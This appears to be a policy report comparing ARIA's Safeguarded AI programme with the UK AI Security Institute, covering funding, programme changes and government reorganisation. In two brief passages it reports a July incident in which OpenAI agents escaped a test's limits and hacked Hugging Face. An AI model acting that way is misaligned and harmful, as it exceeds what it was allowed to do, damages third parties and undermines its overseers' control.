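ARIA gave a different reason for cancelling the second phase of applications. The original plan was to show that companies could offer powerful AI through gatekeepers, which would be safer than letting people use the models directly. This would reduce risk only if the dangerous models were not freely available elsewhere. ARIA said AI had advanced faster than it expected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that the most dangerous dual-use models, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, might not become freely available.

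"Falsifying" is too strong a word. Faster progress does not by itself show that dangerous models will be openly available, which also depends on what companies release and what governments allow. ARIA did not name a model or an event that had settled the question. Ammann writes more cautiously that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. That judgement is reasonable, but it means giving up the political aim that had justified much of the original design.

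ARIA could perhaps have seen the first problem sooner. In both of its 2025 calls, it asked applicants how general improvements in AI would affect their results. It still opened the £18m competition in June, then abandoned it about three months later.

The change also removed a safeguard. In April 2025 ARIA considered the planned machine-learning capabilities so open to misuse that it wanted a non-profit with exceptional security to control them. By November it expected many of the same capabilities to come from AI companies, which do not have to meet ARIA's conditions. ARIA also hopes these companies will use its open-source tools to train better models. Cancelling the grant ended ARIA's attempt to show how such a non-profit should be run, though it did not cause the companies' progress.

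By choosing cybersecurity, ARIA reversed an earlier decision. Its August 2024 call had left out verified software because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, whereas ARIA wanted to change people's view of what was possible. ARIA now justifies the choice by scale and urgency. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written from ARIA's point of view, asks whether AI can help to secure critical software quickly enough to matter as AI also makes attacks easier. Securing this software is a more useful goal than it was in 2024, but also a less distinctive one, and ARIA's own criteria require its programmes to differ from what other funders support.

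### Which events needed ARIA's freedoms?

ARIA's model mattered most at the start. Dalrymple wrote in his thesis that people commonly considered quantitative safety guarantees impossible or impractical. A conventional review panel would therefore probably have rejected a £59m programme based on them, or offered a much smaller grant. At ARIA he had to persuade the chief executive, and the outside experts who commented could not block the programme.

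The £18m grant depended less on ARIA's model. Another public funder could have created a similar non-profit, but would probably have needed ministers' support and a separate business case. A single official there would have been unlikely to set such unusual terms within a few months.

Any funder can cancel a competition before making an award, but ARIA's freedoms let it decide quickly, in two conversations, and keep the money in the programme. If the Treasury had approved £18m specifically for a machine-learning institute, moving the money to mathematical tools would probably have required a new approval.

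ARIA's small size and its leaders' willingness to abandon a plan seem to have contributed as much to that speed as Dalrymple's formal powers as director. He had doubts about the competition but was going to let it continue, and a senior colleague suggested stopping it.

The later events could have happened at almost any funder. Conventional funders also run pilot phases without guaranteeing a second, replace programme leaders and hold competitions for cybersecurity research. ARIA's structure therefore explains the programme's launch and the speed of its first correction better than it explains the turn to cybersecurity, which another funder could have made in response to the same progress in AI.

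### One person's thesis, and the teams that relied on it

The quick decision probably kept ARIA from spending £18m on work that commercial AI would soon have overtaken. But the same people who had designed or approved the plan judged that it had failed and chose its replacement. ARIA announced in November 2025 that it would expand the mathematical tools, and published the full case for the new programme six months later. By then it had committed all the money for the tools, so outsiders could no longer influence that choice.

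Ammann's appointment preserved knowledge of the programme and its teams. But because she had helped to build the programme, ARIA missed a chance for the fresh scrutiny that its fixed terms are supposed to bring. She has made large changes to the programme's purpose, but its central tools are still those Dalrymple proposed. An outsider might have questioned whether to keep them.

Some of the burden fell on applicants. ARIA had paid several teams to prepare for the £18m competition, but teams without such grants could also enter. Besides writing a proposal of 30 to 50 pages, applicants had to find outside funders, and ARIA encouraged them to get conditional commitments from future staff. They knew ARIA might choose nobody, but they had reason to expect it would at least read their proposals.

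The nine applications teams had a weaker claim to further funding, since ARIA had always planned to continue with only two to four projects. But they had spent more than a year on test problems and plans for specific industries. One Oxford team was working on how AI could coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries across Britain's electricity grid. The second phase would have been the obvious way for ARIA to fund a working version.

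HASH, a software company, did better. It had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and it is still developing tools with industrial partners. Vilkinsons (2026), who founded HASH, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that it now also leads the programme's work on how people and AI collaborate. He adds that the company is still investing in AI that builds models of the world, a part of the original plan that ARIA has stepped back from. HASH had existing products that suited the new direction, so its experience may not be typical.

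ARIA had also expected the cancelled non-profit to approve the initial requirements for the programme's software tools in May 2026 and take over their maintenance in 2027. Ammann's thesis lists long-term maintenance among the unanswered questions, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

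## How does Safeguarded AI fit beside the AI Security Institute?

While ARIA was designing Safeguarded AI, the government was building a separate body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), to study the risks of advanced AI. AISI tests AI models, often before companies release them, and advises ministers on what it finds. Safeguarded AI instead pays outside teams to build tools for mathematical proof.

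### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in 2023 as a government team called the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced on 26 October 2023 that it would become the more permanent AI Safety Institute. His science secretary, Michelle Donelan, described it in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) as the first state-backed organisation to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest.

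Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led the work to establish the AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, and is now its director. Clifford was advising the taskforce while chairing ARIA, so he was involved in both organisations from early on.

Peter Kyle (2025), science secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced AISI's current name on 14 February 2025. He told Onwurah that the name better reflected AISI's focus on risks with security implications, such as people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department was addressing elsewhere.

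Kyle's letter kept the risk of AI systems getting out of human control within AISI's work, though the institute's new name could suggest otherwise. Five months later, AISI launched a fund for research on that risk.

Kyle also wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and had set up a team within it to study criminal misuse. ARIA's Act did not give him the power to direct Safeguarded AI in this way.

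### How the two compare

AISI has no Act of Parliament of its own. It was a directorate of DSIT when the 2025 spending review gave it £240m (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). When asked in Parliament about giving it legal powers, ministers Feryal Clark (2025, *AI Security Institute*) and Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025, *AI Security Institute*) both replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. AISI therefore needs companies' agreement to test their models.

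| | AISI | Safeguarded AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department | Programme of a statutory corporation |
| Who sets priorities | Ministers can instruct it | The programme director; ARIA's chief executive approves the budget |
| Closeness to ministers | Works inside the Cabinet Office and advises them | Ministers cannot direct it except on national security |
| Budget | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year | £59m over four years |
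| People | More than 100 technical staff of its own | A small team at ARIA and the outside teams it funds |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, if companies agree | No published arrangement |
| Time horizon | Tests around each release, plus longer research | Several years, ending in 2027 |
| Method | Testing, in-house research and grants | Formal verification |
| Output | Advice, reports and open-source testing tools | Open-source tools for proof, and verified software |

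DSIT planned for ARIA to grow and for AISI to continue at its current scale. Its spending plans (DSIT, 2025) gave AISI £60m a year until 2029–30 to "maintain current operations". ARIA's budget was to rise from £184m in 2025–26 to £400m in 2029–30, and the department said it would look for chances to add more. From 2026–27 to 2029–30, ARIA would receive £1.22bn, about five times as much as AISI.

ARIA spends most of its money on subjects other than AI safety. Safeguarded AI costs about £15m a year on average, roughly a quarter of the AI Security Institute's budget. The institute says it also has priority access to more than £1.5bn worth of public computing facilities.

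AISI's biggest advantage is probably its access to models. In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). In a ministerial answer that March, the government said AISI had found many weaknesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies fixed before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts come from the government, which runs AISI, so they are not independent evidence of how much the testing achieves.

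According to ARIA's latest annual report, Google DeepMind is an unpaid partner that helps ARIA-funded researchers use AI tools. That help may speed up their research, but it is not the same as examining a new model before its public release.

AISI is also much closer to the prime minister than ARIA is. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 to become AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). ARIA's most regular comparable contact was with a senior official who attended three of its four board meetings in 2025–26 as an observer.

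AISI's closeness to government lets it warn the prime minister quickly about a dangerous model. That closeness could also make it harder for AISI to publish findings that embarrass ministers, for example about a company whose investment they want. ARIA can be more independent, but nobody in government has to act on what its teams produce.

Recent cybersecurity work shows how the two differ in practice. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. This finding helps ministers judge how quickly the threat is growing, but AISI tested a narrow set of tasks, so it does not show that models can break into any given system.

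Safeguarded AI's new cybersecurity projects are meant to remove the weaknesses that such models would exploit. A proof about the Android code, for example, would rule out certain kinds of attack on it, however capable the attacker. But ministers could not use that proof to judge what the next AI model can do, or which other software is most at risk.

### The Alignment Project

The clearest link between the two is the Alignment Project, an AISI-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the fund, worth more than £15m, on 30 July 2025 and listed ARIA, Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UKRI among its backers.

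At the time, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the fund was much smaller than Safeguarded AI. The fund was still large for this field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12m on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year.

The fund had grown to £27m by February 2026, including £5.6m from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. It chose 60, in subjects from mathematics to economics. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m.

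The AI Security Institute (AISI) had promised another funding round in summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

ARIA is still listed as a backer, but its contribution does not appear to be public. It may not have been cash. Amazon Web Services, for example, offered up to £5m in computing credits.

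Ammann, then Safeguarded AI's technical specialist, said in the launch announcement that ARIA was particularly interested in "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances for advanced AI systems", which would complement its own programme. In statements published by the AI Security Institute, two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, also praise its pursuit of provable guarantees, which is close to Safeguarded AI's original purpose.

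One grant supports LawZero, the non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is developing a system in which one AI component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This resembles Safeguarded AI's use of a separate proof checker, except that LawZero's checker is itself a trained AI and communicates in ordinary language. LawZero's approach could therefore apply to many questions that nobody can state mathematically, but it cannot offer the certainty of a proof.

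Bengio is also the most visible personal link between the organisations. He has advised AISI and the Alignment Project as well as Safeguarded AI. There is no public record of staff working for both bodies at once.

ARIA and AISI signed a "collaboration agreement" in July 2025. ARIA's annual report lists it among the year's milestones, but the list does not explain what either side agreed to do. The report also names collaboration with other government initiatives as one way ARIA guards against managing its programmes too passively. This suggests that the two bodies do more than talk occasionally, but outsiders cannot tell whether their coordination has changed any decision.

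### The break-up of DSIT

Until July 2026, the same department housed AISI and sponsored ARIA. Andy Burnham abolished that department within days of becoming prime minister. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. ARIA moved to BIST, along with most science and innovation policy.

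The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) argued that technology is the foundation of industry and public services, not a separate sector, so responsibility for it should be placed where it can have the most direct effect. BIST would support companies from their first research to expansion. A new central AI Taskforce would direct the government's overall AI strategy and pursue AI's benefits for growth and public services.

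The Cabinet Office said that moving AI adoption and AISI would help to deliver AI's benefits across government. This explains the first move better than the second, because the Cabinet Office did not say how the changes would improve AISI's testing. A stronger argument for moving AISI is that a body that warns of national emergencies should be close to the prime minister. The move also carries a risk, because AISI now works beside a taskforce whose main purpose is to promote AI.

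Heloise Dunlop, who writes for the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the reorganisation a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Its staff could consider AI alongside other technologies, whereas the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments.

In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, James Ball (2026) considered AI policy the most fragmented area because different departments would oversee AI security, AI adoption and the government's own AI developers. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Clifford, who was still chairing ARIA when ministers announced the reorganisation, called it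 "a big mistake".

Alex Thomas took the opposing view in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, written for the same think tank as Dunlop's article. Thomas welcomed Burnham's new central office, arguing that the centre of government needed more power. The record of the Government Digital Service, which puts public services online, supports both sides. Ball attributes its early success to the Cabinet Office's backing, while Dunlop points out that it struggled to transform government from there.

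Onwurah saw some merit in spreading technology policy across government, but feared that important issues would slip down the agenda. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that Onwurah wrote to the three departments' secretaries of state to ask which teams would go where, with a deadline of 21 August for replies. They replied on 8 September, according to the Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

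Their letter confirmed that, after seven weeks, the government had still not settled which departments would take some policy areas and corporate functions, as MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported. Ministers expected to finish the transfers by the end of September. The Cabinet Office would lead on AI strategy, but BIST would keep some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure.

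Onwurah's letter to Narayan on 4 September shows how the split can complicate scrutiny. Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked about Clifford's job and about an incident in July in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She also asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

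McDonald, at BIST, answered the questions about ARIA. Narayan seemed the right person to answer all the questions, since he holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, but he does not appear to have published a reply to those about AI safety.

Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee had wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The reorganisation may explain some of the delay. ARIA's independence often raises questions about accountability, but AISI was slow to answer Parliament despite being inside government.

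### Complements, duplicates or a hedge?

The main argument for calling Safeguarded AI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) duplicates is AISI's Alignment Project. Both have paid outside researchers to look for mathematical guarantees about AI, and both now work on cybersecurity and on making society more resilient. Their social research can look similar too. According to ARIA, Safeguarded AI's 2025 projects included one at the University of Warwick on combining people's different preferences about AI safety, while the Alignment Project supports economists studying the rules and incentives around AI systems.

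Some duplication between the two is useful when nobody knows which approach will work. AISI's fund gives dozens of separate teams up to £1m each, while Safeguarded AI asks its teams to contribute to one set of tools. Safeguarded AI's shift towards securing ordinary software has also reduced the overlap, since most alignment research concerns how AI systems themselves behave.

A better argument is that Britain is backing both testing and proof, so that if either disappoints, the other will still be useful. Testing can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, and its results go out of date as models improve. In its first report on trends in advanced AI, AISI found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models it had tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Hugging Face incident later showed that other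 AI agents could cause harm outside a test. Proofs could offer more lasting protection, but they may never cover more than a small part of the software and behaviour that matters.

Having both AISI and Safeguarded AI also hedges against a change in political priorities. A minister who lost interest in AI risk could give AISI different work almost immediately, but would find it much harder to redirect Safeguarded AI. Nobody seems to have planned this, since ministers created AISI but did not choose Safeguarded AI. The hedge is incomplete because both depend on public money and on a few AI companies. AISI needs those companies' permission to test their models, and Safeguarded AI's plan relies on their models for much of the work of finding proofs.

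On balance, the two complement each other. AISI can find out which attacks new models can carry out, and Safeguarded AI can try to make important software immune to them. AISI's early access to models would be especially valuable, because a proof can take months and attackers may start using a new model on the day of its release. AISI could tell Ammann's team which kinds of software the newest models attack most successfully, as far as its agreements with companies allow. The July 2025 collaboration agreement may already provide for this, but neither organisation appears to have published it.
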